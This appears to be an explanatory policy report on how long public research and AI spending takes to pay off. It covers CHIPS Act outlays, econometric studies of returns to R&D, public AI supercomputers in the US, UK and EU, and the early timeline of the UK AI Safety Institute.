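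## Statistical studies of research appropriations

Economists have measured how long public research money takes to make the whole economy more productive, whereas audits record how long a weapon or a spacecraft takes to reach its users. For American civilian research, the productivity gain becomes clear only about eight years after the appropriation and lasts until at least year 15. Part of the delay comes from the time agencies take to pay the money out.

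### How quickly the money leaves the Treasury

When Congress considers a spending bill, the Congressional Budget Office forecasts how much the government will pay out in each later year. Its forecast for the CHIPS Act, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022), came out 19 days before President Biden signed the law. It covers $52.7 billion, of which $50 billion is for chip factories and research and $2.7 billion is for smaller related funds.

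| Fiscal year | Becomes available ($ billion) | Expected payments ($ billion) | Spend-out rate (% of the $52.7 billion) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 10.3 | 14.4 |
| 2025 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 17.3 | 46.5 |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 61.9 |
| 2028 | 0 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 74.2 |
| 2029 | 0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 83.6 |
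| 2030 | 0 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 90.7 |
| 2031 | 0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 95.9 |

If the government spreads its payments evenly over each fiscal year, the average payment in a year falls on 1 April. The fiscal 2023 payments then come 0.64 years after the signing on 9 August 2022, the fiscal 2024 payments 1.64 years after it, and so on. Weighting each delay by that year's payments gives the average:

(2.204 × 0.64 + 5.410 × 1.64 + … + 2.758 × 8.64) ÷ 50.544 ≈ 4.4 years

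This average slightly understates the delay, because CBO expected about $2.2 billion to remain unpaid in September 2031. If the government paid all of that the following year, the average would be 4.6 years.

Congress caused some of the delay by releasing the money in yearly portions until fiscal 2027. Measured from the day each portion became available, the average delay is about three and a half years. Delays under the same law also varied widely with the purpose of the money. CBO expected the government to pay out 89 percent of a small sum for Supreme Court security in the first full fiscal year, compared with 4 percent of the chip money. The tax credit for chip factories, which companies claim on their tax returns instead of negotiating an award, had an average delay of about 2.6 years.

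CBO's forecast implies payments of about $21 billion by the end of April 2026, but factories and research had received less than $14 billion by then, even though Commerce had paid Intel early.

TSMC's first Arizona factory, however, began production about two years before the average dollar was due to leave the Treasury.

### 257 changes in research budgets

American productivity growth has slowed since the late 1960s, and public investment in research declined over the same period. This is weak evidence that the decline in investment caused the slowdown, since growth in public infrastructure and business research could also explain the earlier, faster productivity growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to isolate the effect of public research money. The figures below come from their December 2025 revision.

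"The Returns to Government R&D" measures time from the appropriation, not the outlay. Companies can react to a vote before any money arrives, as chipmakers seem to have done in 2021, so counting from the payment could get the timing wrong. The data cover fiscal 1947 to 2019 and the research budgets of five agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal research spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation, which mostly funds university research.

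Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for large changes in agencies' research budgets, meaning a rise of at least 5 percent or a fall of at least 2.5 percent after inflation. They found 257, about two thirds of them increases. For each one, they read budget documents, presidential speeches, congressional committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had acted.

Fieldhouse and Mertens set aside 46 changes in appropriations that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money NIH received in the 2009 stimulus. Economies usually recover from recessions anyway, so including stimulus money could make research appear to have caused the recovery. The other 211 changes were made for other reasons. For example, NIH's budget rose after President Nixon declared a "war on cancer" in 1971, and funding for nuclear weapons research fell after several arms-control treaties (Fieldhouse and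 Mertens, *Online Appendix to The Returns to Government R&D*, 2023).

The next step was a technique called local projections, which runs a separate regression for each of the 60 quarters after an appropriation. In simplified form, the equation is:

productivity in quarter t + h = constant + γ(h) × appropriation change in quarter t + controls + error

Productivity here is total factor productivity, the part of business output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Fieldhouse and Mertens express the change in appropriations as a share of government research capital, which is the accumulated value of past research less about 16 percent a year for ageing. The coefficient γ(h) is the effect on productivity h quarters later. At h = 40, for example, the regression compares productivity ten years after big increases in appropriations with productivity ten years after cuts or periods of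 little change.

The controls remove other influences that were visible before the vote, including past productivity, earlier appropriations, business research and the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies. Share prices help because investors may notice a promising technology before Congress does, in which case productivity would have risen without the extra money.

### Eight to fifteen years for civilian research

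Civilian research spending changes little in the first 18 months after an increase in appropriations and peaks after about six years. Research capital peaks later, after eight to ten years, because it keeps growing as long as new research adds more than ageing removes.

Slow payment explains only part of this delay. One budget increase tends to be followed by others, and the method counts the later increases as part of the response to the first. Apollo's spending, for instance, peaked about five years after its first large appropriation because Congress kept increasing its budget.

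| Outcome | Response to a rise in civilian research appropriations |
|---|---|
| Research spending | Peaks after about 6 years |
| Number of researchers | Higher in years 3 to 8, by up to 0.5% |
| New books on technology | Higher in years 3 to 8 |
| Patents, weighted by economic value | Higher in years 7 to 13, by up to 2% |
| New science and engineering PhDs | Higher from year 7 or 8, by just over 1% at the peak |
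| Government research capital | Peaks in years 8 to 10 |
| Business productivity | Clearly higher in years 8 to 15, by about 0.2% at the end |

The percentages are for an increase in appropriations that raises government research capital by 1 percent at its peak. The effects appear in a plausible order, first on people and publications, then on patents and finally on productivity. An increase for NASA took longer to affect productivity than one for the other civilian agencies, but the eventual gain was similar.

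Some of the 0.2 percent comes from public construction rather than research, because state and local governments build more schools, universities, roads and water systems after civilian research money increases. For each extra dollar of civilian research capital, the stock of public structures grows by up to $1.46 after about eight years. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute this to economic growth and to the overhead payments in university grants, which help pay for buildings. The link is still odd enough that the estimates may be picking up something else about those years, such as the road building of the 1960s. Fieldhouse and Mertens checked whether federal transfers to the states had risen at the same time and found that, if anything, they had fallen.

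Fieldhouse and Mertens separated the effect of research from that of infrastructure by subtracting the productivity gain expected from the extra infrastructure, based on other studies. The remaining gain was about 0.11 percent for each 1 percent increase in research capital. Government research capital averages about $6 for every $100 of GDP, so a 1 percent increase is 6 cents, and 0.11 percent of GDP is 11 cents a year. An extra dollar of research capital therefore adds nearly $2 a year to output. Across their methods, they estimated a yearly return of 140 to 210 percent, well above the 55 percent that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen had estimated for private research.

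With infrastructure removed, productivity and research capital rise and fall roughly in proportion. Much of the eight-year wait therefore seems to be the time needed to fund and carry out the research, with a shorter delay before businesses benefit.

### Military research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from military research within 15 years. In their main estimate, productivity was higher from about year two to year eight, but the gain then disappeared. The estimated effect of 1 percent more research capital on productivity ranges from −0.13 to 0.20 percent depending on the method, with wide margins of error, so the data are consistent with a gain, a loss or no effect.

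Secrecy is one likely reason for the difference, since companies cannot copy research they are not allowed to see. Military and civilian budgets also pay for different work. Up to 66 cents of each additional dollar of military research spending goes to developing products, while up to 32 cents of each additional civilian dollar goes to basic research, which tends to be useful to more people.

Fifteen years may also be too short, since most households that went online did so roughly 30 years or more after DARPA started paying for ARPANET. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, which found that military research raised productivity across a group of rich countries.

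### How firm the civilian estimate is

The 0.11 percent estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15. Much of that precision comes from the space race, when NASA's budget changed more than any other civilian budget. Without NASA, the estimate is still 0.11, but the interval widens to 0.08 to 0.20. When Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded NASA and also estimated the effects of civilian and military capital separately, the interval included zero.

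The data cover 74 years, or fewer than five separate 15-year periods. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that confidence intervals for such long horizons tend to be too narrow. The estimate also depends on how fast research loses value, which is hard to measure. It would be 0.18 if research never lost value and 0.09 if research lost value twice as fast as they assume.

Including all the appropriation changes gave almost the same result, so the judgements about Congress's motives mattered little. This is reassuring because another reader might have classified some of the 257 changes differently.

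In *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, an earlier summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Fieldhouse and Mertens credited public research with about a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War. They lowered this to about a fifth in the 2025 revision. They caution that their results are averages for the whole post-war period and that future returns may differ. In 2018 CBO wrote that economists had not settled how long federal research spending takes to affect the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens have given the best answer so far for the United States, but it comes from one country's history and depends heavily on one decade.

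### NASA's contractors

National statistics cannot show which companies gained. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) uses manufacturing data for 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992 to study the places where NASA's contractors worked. Because NASA chose capable companies that might have grown quickly anyway, simply comparing places with and without contracts would be misleading.

Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space programme needed. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already worked on those technologies. This list was useful because Soviet engineers did not choose technologies according to which American companies were about to do well. They then compared aerospace and electronics industries in the counties with this earlier work with other industries and places,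 before and after the space race began.

In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published study, Kantor said that the favoured industries expanded by 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. Output and employment rose during the space race itself. The effects on capital and on NASA-funded patents were larger after 1972, which suggests that they took longer to build up. The main estimates divide the years after 1958 into only two periods, so they cannot measure the lag more precisely. Records of NASA-funded patents are also incomplete for the early years.

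The companies hired more people and produced more, but the productivity of their workers and machines did not rise in either period. The effects were not much larger by the late 1980s and early 1990s, when knowledge that spreads slowly should have had time to affect the results.

In their working paper, Kantor and Whalley estimated that each dollar of NASA contracts added about $1.60 to local manufacturing output. In the published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025) put the figure at about 30 cents and called the economic effects "only modest". Such a large revision is a reason to put little weight on the exact number, but they found no productivity gain in either version.

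Kantor and Whalley's county study seems to contradict Fieldhouse and Mertens, who found that NASA appropriations on their own raised national productivity. Both could be right. Kantor and Whalley compare counties with each other, so their results would not show a gain that reached every county equally. They also leave out NASA's own research centres and its grants to universities, where more of the basic research took place. But the national estimate for NASA relies mostly on one rise and fall in its budget, at a time when much else in the economy was changing. The county study is better designed to measure local effects, and it makes a large gain for the contractors' own regions unlikely.

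### CERN's suppliers

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent more than 4 billion Swiss francs to build the Large Hadron Collider. Much of the equipment did not exist when CERN ordered it, so suppliers had to invent it. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) measured how long suppliers took to turn this experience into patents.

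The companies in the sample received their first orders at different times between 1995 and 2008, so in any given year the researchers could compare companies that already supplied CERN with others that would do so later. Suppliers filed more patents and were more likely to file their first one, but the difference became statistically significant only five to eight years after the first order. The published version, *Big science and innovation* (Bastianin, 2021), gives the same range.

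Comparing early suppliers with later ones is fairer than comparing them with companies that never worked for CERN, but CERN may still have gone first to the companies most ready to innovate.

The five to eight years cover only part of the full lag after a government's decision. They run from an order, placed after CERN's member states have agreed to pay, to a patent application. Economists call the time from the start of a research project to its completion the gestation lag, and the time from completion to commercial use the application lag. An older study that Bastianin and colleagues cite found that revenue from a new technology could take several years to a decade to arrive.

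Interviews with 28 suppliers help explain the wait. Three quarters said that working with CERN had greatly improved their technical knowledge, but the effect on sales was weaker. An Italian company lost money because it had to invest before it knew the exact specifications. A German maker of superconducting cable had to cut staff after it delivered its order. CERN got its parts years before most of the suppliers could expect to sell anything new to other customers.

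### Delivery and productivity

The lags in these studies start and stop at different events, and none of them stops at first capability.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | CHIPS Act signed | Average dollar paid | 4.4 years (forecast) |
| Bastianin and colleagues | First CERN order | Supplier files more patents | 5 to 8 years |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Civilian appropriation takes effect | Research capital peaks | 8 to 10 years |
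| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Civilian appropriation takes effect | National productivity clearly higher | About 8 years |
| Kantor and Whalley | Space race begins | Local productivity higher | No gain found by 1992 |

Unlike the delivery of a technology, a productivity gain has no exact date. Economists infer it from national statistics and can detect it only when it stands out from everything else that moves the economy, so the true gain may start before then. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that output per hour began to rise after about three years, long before the effect on total factor productivity became statistically clear. With shorter or noisier data, the same gain would seem to arrive even later.

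Productivity also depends on more steps. The number of new PhDs takes seven or eight years to rise, which Fieldhouse and Mertens point out is roughly the time a professor needs to win a grant, recruit a student and see the student graduate. Companies then have to hire the graduates, develop products and persuade customers to buy them. The melanoma drug from the genome project, for example, won approval 11 years after the draft sequence.

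A programme can achieve its goal without raising productivity. Apollo reached the Moon, but Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gain in the industries that built it. Kantor considers the geopolitical benefits real, according to his employer, Florida State University (2026). In the interview, Whalley argued that people should judge such a programme by how much they value the mission. Conversely, DARPA's driverless Army vehicle never entered service, but the same initiative supported progress in speech recognition.

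The eight-year figure is therefore a poor forecast of when a new laboratory will open or a new computer will start running. It may also underestimate how long a new institution takes to affect the economy, because most of the appropriations that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied went to agencies that already had staff, laboratories and ways of awarding grants.

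## Public computing capacity for AI

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments have tried to provide capacity for universities, public bodies and small firms. Britain opened a new machine less than two years after choosing its site. The United States took three years to open a pilot that runs on computers other organisations already owned. The European Union (EU) is still waiting for bids to build centres it announced in February 2025.

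### The US National AI Research Resource

The January 2021 defence law that authorised the chip subsidies also contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act required the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office to set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing time, data and software that their universities could not afford. The Act provided no funding to build the resource.

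The task force started work in June 2021 and reported in January 2023, recommending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has not approved anything near that sum. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, and it opened 86 days later, on 24 January 2024. The three years between the law and the pilot consisted of about two years for the task force, nine months of waiting for a decision on its report, and less than three months of preparing the pilot.

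NSF could move that quickly because it bought very little. Government agencies lent time on machines they already ran, and companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft donated computing and software. By September 2025, 14 other agencies and 28 private partners were taking part, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators served in the first two and a half years, across all 50 states, but doesn't show how much computing each one received. The donations depend on the partners' continued goodwill.

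The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF now wants to make the resource permanent. In September 2025 it invited proposals for an operations centre, and on 1 September 2026 it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million award. NSF took a year to choose the winner, four times as long as it took to prepare the pilot.

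The award pays for a single web portal, user support, training and coordination among the organisations that supply computers and data. NSF's call for proposals ruled out buying or running the hardware for researchers' projects, and the centre may not use the award for its own research or for competitions to fund new resources. At $7 million a year, the award is less than 2 percent of the yearly sum the task force recommended. The hardware has to come from other budgets, such as the one for the large NSF computing facility that the Texas centre leads, or from donors.

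The first capability came in January 2024, three years after the law. Congress never made the large appropriation, so the appropriation lag cannot be measured, and there is no date for full capability at the scale the task force proposed.

### Isambard-AI

In March 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI Research Resource, separate from the exascale computer planned for Edinburgh. The largest part of the resource is Isambard-AI, a machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips at the University of Bristol.

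| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ministers announce £100 million for AI computing |
| July 2023 | Officials ask computing centres whether they could host a large machine within 12 months |
| 13 September 2023 | Ministers name Bristol as the host |
| Mid-October 2023 | The university signs a contract with HPE |
| 1 November 2023 | Ministers raise the total to £300 million, with £225 million for Isambard-AI |
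| 26 March 2024 | Engineers power up a first phase of 168 chips |
| 17 July 2025 | The full machine launches |
| August 2025 | Researchers start using the full machine |

The steps in 2023 and 2024 come mostly from the Bristol team's account, *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024). The two sums come from the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, and the August date from the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

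Bristol was already preparing a smaller machine, Isambard 3, when officials called. It had found a car park on a science park with up to 5 megawatts of power available. Planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with the six months or more that the city centre would have required. Bristol had also chosen a modular data centre, which a manufacturer builds in sections and delivers by truck. Workers assembled the first one in 24 hours, and its 168 chips were running about two weeks after it arrived. Nvidia was already selling these chips.

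The available power determined the size of the machine. Bristol first proposed 3,000 chips, and the government asked for as many as would fit within 5 megawatts.

The University of Bristol described the pace of Isambard-AI as unprecedented and said that such projects usually take three to five years from funding to deployment. "Unprecedented" is too strong if the time is measured from the contract, because Isambard-AI took about 22 months to reach its users and Japan's Fugaku took 23. Most of the time was saved before the contract. Britain signed it seven months after the budget announcement, while Japan had to design a new processor first.

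The full Isambard-AI system also opened seven months later than planned. In April 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected it to be in production by the end of the year. Selected users had access to the 168 chips of the first phase, about 3 percent of the total, before the full system opened. University pages give different dates for when these users gained access, either summer or late 2024.

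The Labour government shelved other computing plans in August 2024 but kept Isambard-AI, for which HPE had already held the contract for ten months.

### AI Factories and AI Gigafactories

EuroHPC, the EU's joint buyer of supercomputers, runs two AI programmes, AI Factories and AI Gigafactories. An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre with extra staff, and often a new machine, to help start-ups and researchers use it for AI. EuroHPC oversees 19 of them and 13 smaller "antennas" (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). An AI Gigafactory is planned as a much larger commercial data centre, led by a group of companies, in which public bodies buy computing time.

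| Step | AI Factories | AI Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | January 2024 | February 2025 |
| Legal basis | June 2024 | January 2026 |
| Call | September 2024 | July 2026 |
| First sites chosen | December 2024 | Early 2027 (planned) |
| Announcement to first choice | 11 months | about 2 years |

The same institution took half as long with the smaller programme. The Factories were planned for sites that already had computer halls, staff and electricity, in countries that already belonged to EuroHPC, and the money was in a budget the EU had adopted. The comparison slightly overstates their speed, because choosing a site adds no capacity. Five of the first seven planned to install new machines, and buying such machines takes EuroHPC years, as it did with JUPITER.

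Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced the Gigafactories with a promise to mobilise €20 billion. The Commission received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. EuroHPC's founding regulation did not cover facilities of this kind, so the Council amended it in January 2026. Officials had planned to open the bidding in May but opened it on 30 July, when only about ten groups were expected to bid, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. The Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, had lost some of its enthusiasm for the tender and was building a data centre near Berlin without a subsidy.

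Much of the trouble is that the funding is not yet secured. The EU and the member states now plan to provide about €10 billion, split equally, and hope for €20 billion more from private investors. Bertuzzi reports in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* that the EU can commit only €1 billion of its €5 billion under its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which the member states are still negotiating. If seven gigafactories shared the first €1 billion equally, each would get about €143 million towards a facility that the Commission expects to cost at least €4 billion.

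The EU and participating states promise to buy computing time from AI Gigafactories once they are running, rather than pay for their construction, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's purchases can equal at most 17 percent of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. For a centre with €3 billion of equipment, the EU could buy up to €510 million of time. The companies have to raise the full cost first and borrow against the promised purchases.

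Outlays will be almost zero until after first capability. The government pays even later than it does under the milestone payments for American chip factories. This protects taxpayers well if a site is never finished, but the companies carry the risk that the second-phase money does not come.

The deadline for bids has moved three times since the call opened. The call has two lots, one offering up to €500 million of EU money per site and the other up to €1 billion.

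| Date of change | Deadline for Lot 1 | Deadline for Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 (call) | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| Late November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The October extension came after nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC moved the first lot to February so that member states could finish their budget procedures and make their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The latest change was meant to give bidders for the second lot more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). In Sedlák's *Sliby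 vs. realita*, a manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to bid, complained that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional.

In November, while the tender was still open, Brussels also began to require more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's more expensive products, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The bidders then had to redo part of their costings.

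EuroHPC expects the centres to start operating within 18 months of selection, and the Commission hoped they would open in mid-2028. For the first lot, the full 18 months would now end after that date, because bids are not due until February 2027. If EuroHPC chose the winners at the end of March, the centres would open around the end of September 2028.

### Where the time went

Isambard-AI and the Gigafactories went through similar stages, so their timetables can be compared. The Gigafactory column assumes selection at the end of March 2027 and construction on schedule.

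| Stage | Isambard-AI (months) | AI Gigafactories (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to legal basis | 0 | 11 |
| Preparing to invite hosts or bids | 4 | 7 |
| Choosing the site or bidder | 2 | 8 |
| Agreeing the supply contract | 1 | 0 (part of the bid) |
| Building until users have access | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 29 | 44 |

On this timetable the EU would spend 26 months on law, budgets and tendering, and 18 on building. Britain took seven months to reach a contract. Preparing a legal basis and agreeing a budget before the announcement would have saved the EU most of a year, while a faster builder could save only a few months.

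To reach a contract quickly, British officials canvassed a few computing centres instead of holding a long competition. The university then ran what McIntosh-Smith and colleagues call a rapid procurement, which HPE won while already supplying Isambard 3 for the same site. Rival suppliers had little time to prepare an offer, so the government may have paid more than it needed to. The EU is spending far more in many more countries, so it would need longer to design a tender that losing bidders could not fairly challenge, even if every national budget were ready.

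Neither column includes power as a stage, because Bristol already had its 5 megawatts and the EU leaves the problem to the bidders, who must show that their sites have enough capacity. The Next Web gives the planned size of a Gigafactory as one gigawatt, 200 times the supply at Bristol. A site that wins without a firm grid connection could take much longer than the 18 months, and nobody will know which sites those are until the companies start building.

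### How fast companies build

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large private data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to its *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a wider range for big sites, from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation.

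Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. The site was to run on its own gas-fired generators at first and take more power from the grid later. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Elon Musk's xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, after being told that it would take two years. xAI put the cluster in an empty factory, so the 122 days do not include time to construct a building.

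Epoch AI measures these times from visible land clearing or construction, which is a later starting point than that of an appropriation lag and leaves out the search for land, the financing and the negotiations with the power company. If nobody has reported when a site began operating, Epoch assumes it opened 150 days after the roof was finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. A company can also shrink a project without appearing slow. For example, Crusoe cut its plans for another Texas site from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

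Public builders do not look slow when measured from the same starting point as companies. The Bristol team had begun the groundwork for the main part of Isambard-AI by April 2024, and researchers were using it 16 months later. The EU's 18 months is similar, though for a far larger facility. Companies are faster before construction, because a board can approve a site, a budget and a supplier at one meeting. They also build at a scale that hardly any public programme has attempted.

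### What a delay costs

A late telescope can still see the same stars. A late AI computer is worth less, at least for anyone who wants to work at the level of the leading companies, because those companies keep building bigger ones. Suppose the largest private site grows by a factor *g* each year and a government has fixed the size of its machine. Call the machine's planned standing its capacity divided by that of the largest private site on the day it was due. If it arrives *L* years later, the private site has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *L* times, so:

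standing on delivery = planned standing ÷ g^L

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a yearly growth factor of *g* = 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Power grows more slowly because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a yearly factor of 2.7 for the computing capacity of leading company systems up to early 2025.

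| Measure of private growth | *g* | Standing left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, largest site | 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Performance, leading company systems | 2.7 | 37% | 14% | 1.9% |
| Power, largest site | 2.3 | 44% | 19% | 3.6% |

A machine that would have matched the largest private site on schedule would have less than a tenth of that site's capacity if it opened two years late, and less than a hundredth if it opened four years late. Isambard-AI's seven-month delay halved its capacity relative to the largest site, though it would have been far behind even on time. xAI said that the first Colossus had about 100,000 chips when it started up in August 2024. Isambard-AI has 5,448 similar chips, about 5 percent as many. The trend implies that when it opened, a year after Colossus, it had less than 2 percent of the largest site's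 capacity.

The formula can also convert a gap in capacity into years. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. At a growth factor of 3.3 a year, Horinger is a little over two years behind.

A government that expects a delay can order a larger machine to compensate. To have a tenth of the leading capacity on delivery, it must order a machine with a third of the capacity of today's largest site if delivery takes one year, slightly more than that site's capacity if it takes two, and nearly 12 times its capacity if it takes four. Few treasuries would approve the machine needed for a four-year delivery.

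The table assumes that the machine never changes, which is true once a supplier has started making it. A delay before the order does less harm, because the buyer can choose newer chips. If a fixed budget bought 40 percent more computing each year (an assumed figure), *g* would become 3.3/1.4, and a two-year wait would leave 18 percent of the planned standing instead of 9. Brussels tightened the chip requirements in November, which kept its centres more current but gave bidders more work. A site's power supply is harder to update. Using the growth rate for power, a one-gigawatt centre announced in February 2025 and opened in mid-2028 would have about 6 percent of the standing it would have had when announced.

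Growth may not stay constant for four years. The seven-month doubling rests on little more than two years of records, set by a handful of sites, and Epoch's projections to 2028 include unfinished sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because companies that once rented chips must now wait for new data centres and chip factories. The one-year column is therefore the most reliable, and the four-year column probably exaggerates the loss. Even at an annual growth factor of 2, however, four years would leave only 6 percent.

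Even if public machines were delivered on time, they would not keep pace with those of companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and company systems by 2.7, so the public systems' size relative to company systems fell by about 30 percent a year.

### Do researchers need the largest machines?

Most users of public computing are not trying to match the leading companies. In the first half of 2025 almost 60 projects used a total of about 100,000 chip-hours on the first phase of Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). That is an average of roughly 1,700 chip-hours per project, equivalent to running eight chips for nine days. The full machine could have done all of this computing in 18 hours. The projects included work on medical imaging,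 chemistry and the adaptation of existing language models, which remains useful even when companies build larger data centres.

When a machine is delayed, these users lose the work they could have done on it. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, so its seven-month delay meant the loss of roughly 28 million. Before it opened, the largest public AI machines in Britain, apart from Cambridge's Dawn, had a few hundred older chips. Researchers in Britain gained more from the first thousand chips than from any improvement in the country's ranking.

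The first phase's usage figures are limited evidence of demand, because people ask for what they think they can get, and that phase had only 168 chips and admitted only selected users. They used about 15 percent of its capacity, which might mean that demand was low or that a new system with few users was hard to work with. Demand has since been larger. The University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* reports that more than 80 teams had applied by the launch of the full machine. Its *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards to British start-ups of up to a million chip-hours each, enough to occupy the entire machine for more than a week.

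The computing needed for a modest project also grows. If a typical researcher's needs rise by half each year, an assumption chosen only for illustration, a fixed machine that arrives two years late will meet 44 percent of the need it was designed to meet in full. That 56 percent loss is serious, but much smaller than the 91 percent in the table of standings. Planners should survey their own users to estimate how fast their needs are growing, and use that rate in the formula.

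The reply works well for the American pilot, where most of the 900 teams had little access to computing and needed some. It also applies to much of Isambard-AI's work, including the safety research for which ministers gave a government AI taskforce priority access. It applies less well to the Gigafactories, which EuroHPC's call describes as places for training frontier models. A company that wants to train one will compare a centre opening in 2028 with whatever it can rent that year.

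## Public AI safety programmes

Governments also pay for AI safety, meaning work to make AI systems act as their makers intend and to stop people from misusing or stealing them. A state can hire staff to test AI models, fund outside researchers, construct buildings that protect models from foreign spies, or run a crash project on the scale of Apollo. Britain and the United States each published their first model tests about 13 months after announcing a testing body. The secure buildings and the crash project are still proposals, so estimates of how long they would take have to come from other programmes.

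### Staff who test models

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, according to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). A foundation model is a large AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ministers copied the design of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The new taskforce had the same delegated authority, and its chair reported directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

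| Date | Step | Months from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million in start-up money | 0 |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair | 2 |
| September 2023 | Advisory board and first researchers in place | 4 |
| November 2023 | New name, the AI Safety Institute, and demonstrations at the first global AI safety summit | 6 |
| February 2024 | Two dozen researchers; tests of models before their release have begun | 9 |
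| May 2024 | First published results, on five models | 13 |
| December 2025 | Report on trends across two years of tests | 32 |

The September entry comes from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and the February staff figure comes from the AI Safety Institute (2024). The last row refers to the report that the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025.

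Parliament votes money for whole departments, so no Act gives a date for the £100 million, and the announcement is the best available start date. The end date depends on who the users are. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes its tests as a basis for governments to decide whether and how to intervene, which makes ministers and officials the main users. On that reading, first capability came by February 2024, when AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release. If the public are counted as the users, the end date is May 2024.

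The first results published by the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) were modest. AISI tested five models already in public use, in April 2024 according to its *Fourth progress report*. It gave the models colours instead of names, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted, so nobody outside could tell which company's product had which weakness. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned both the tests and the voluntary arrangement with companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. AISI says that the tests are not "government safety certificates".

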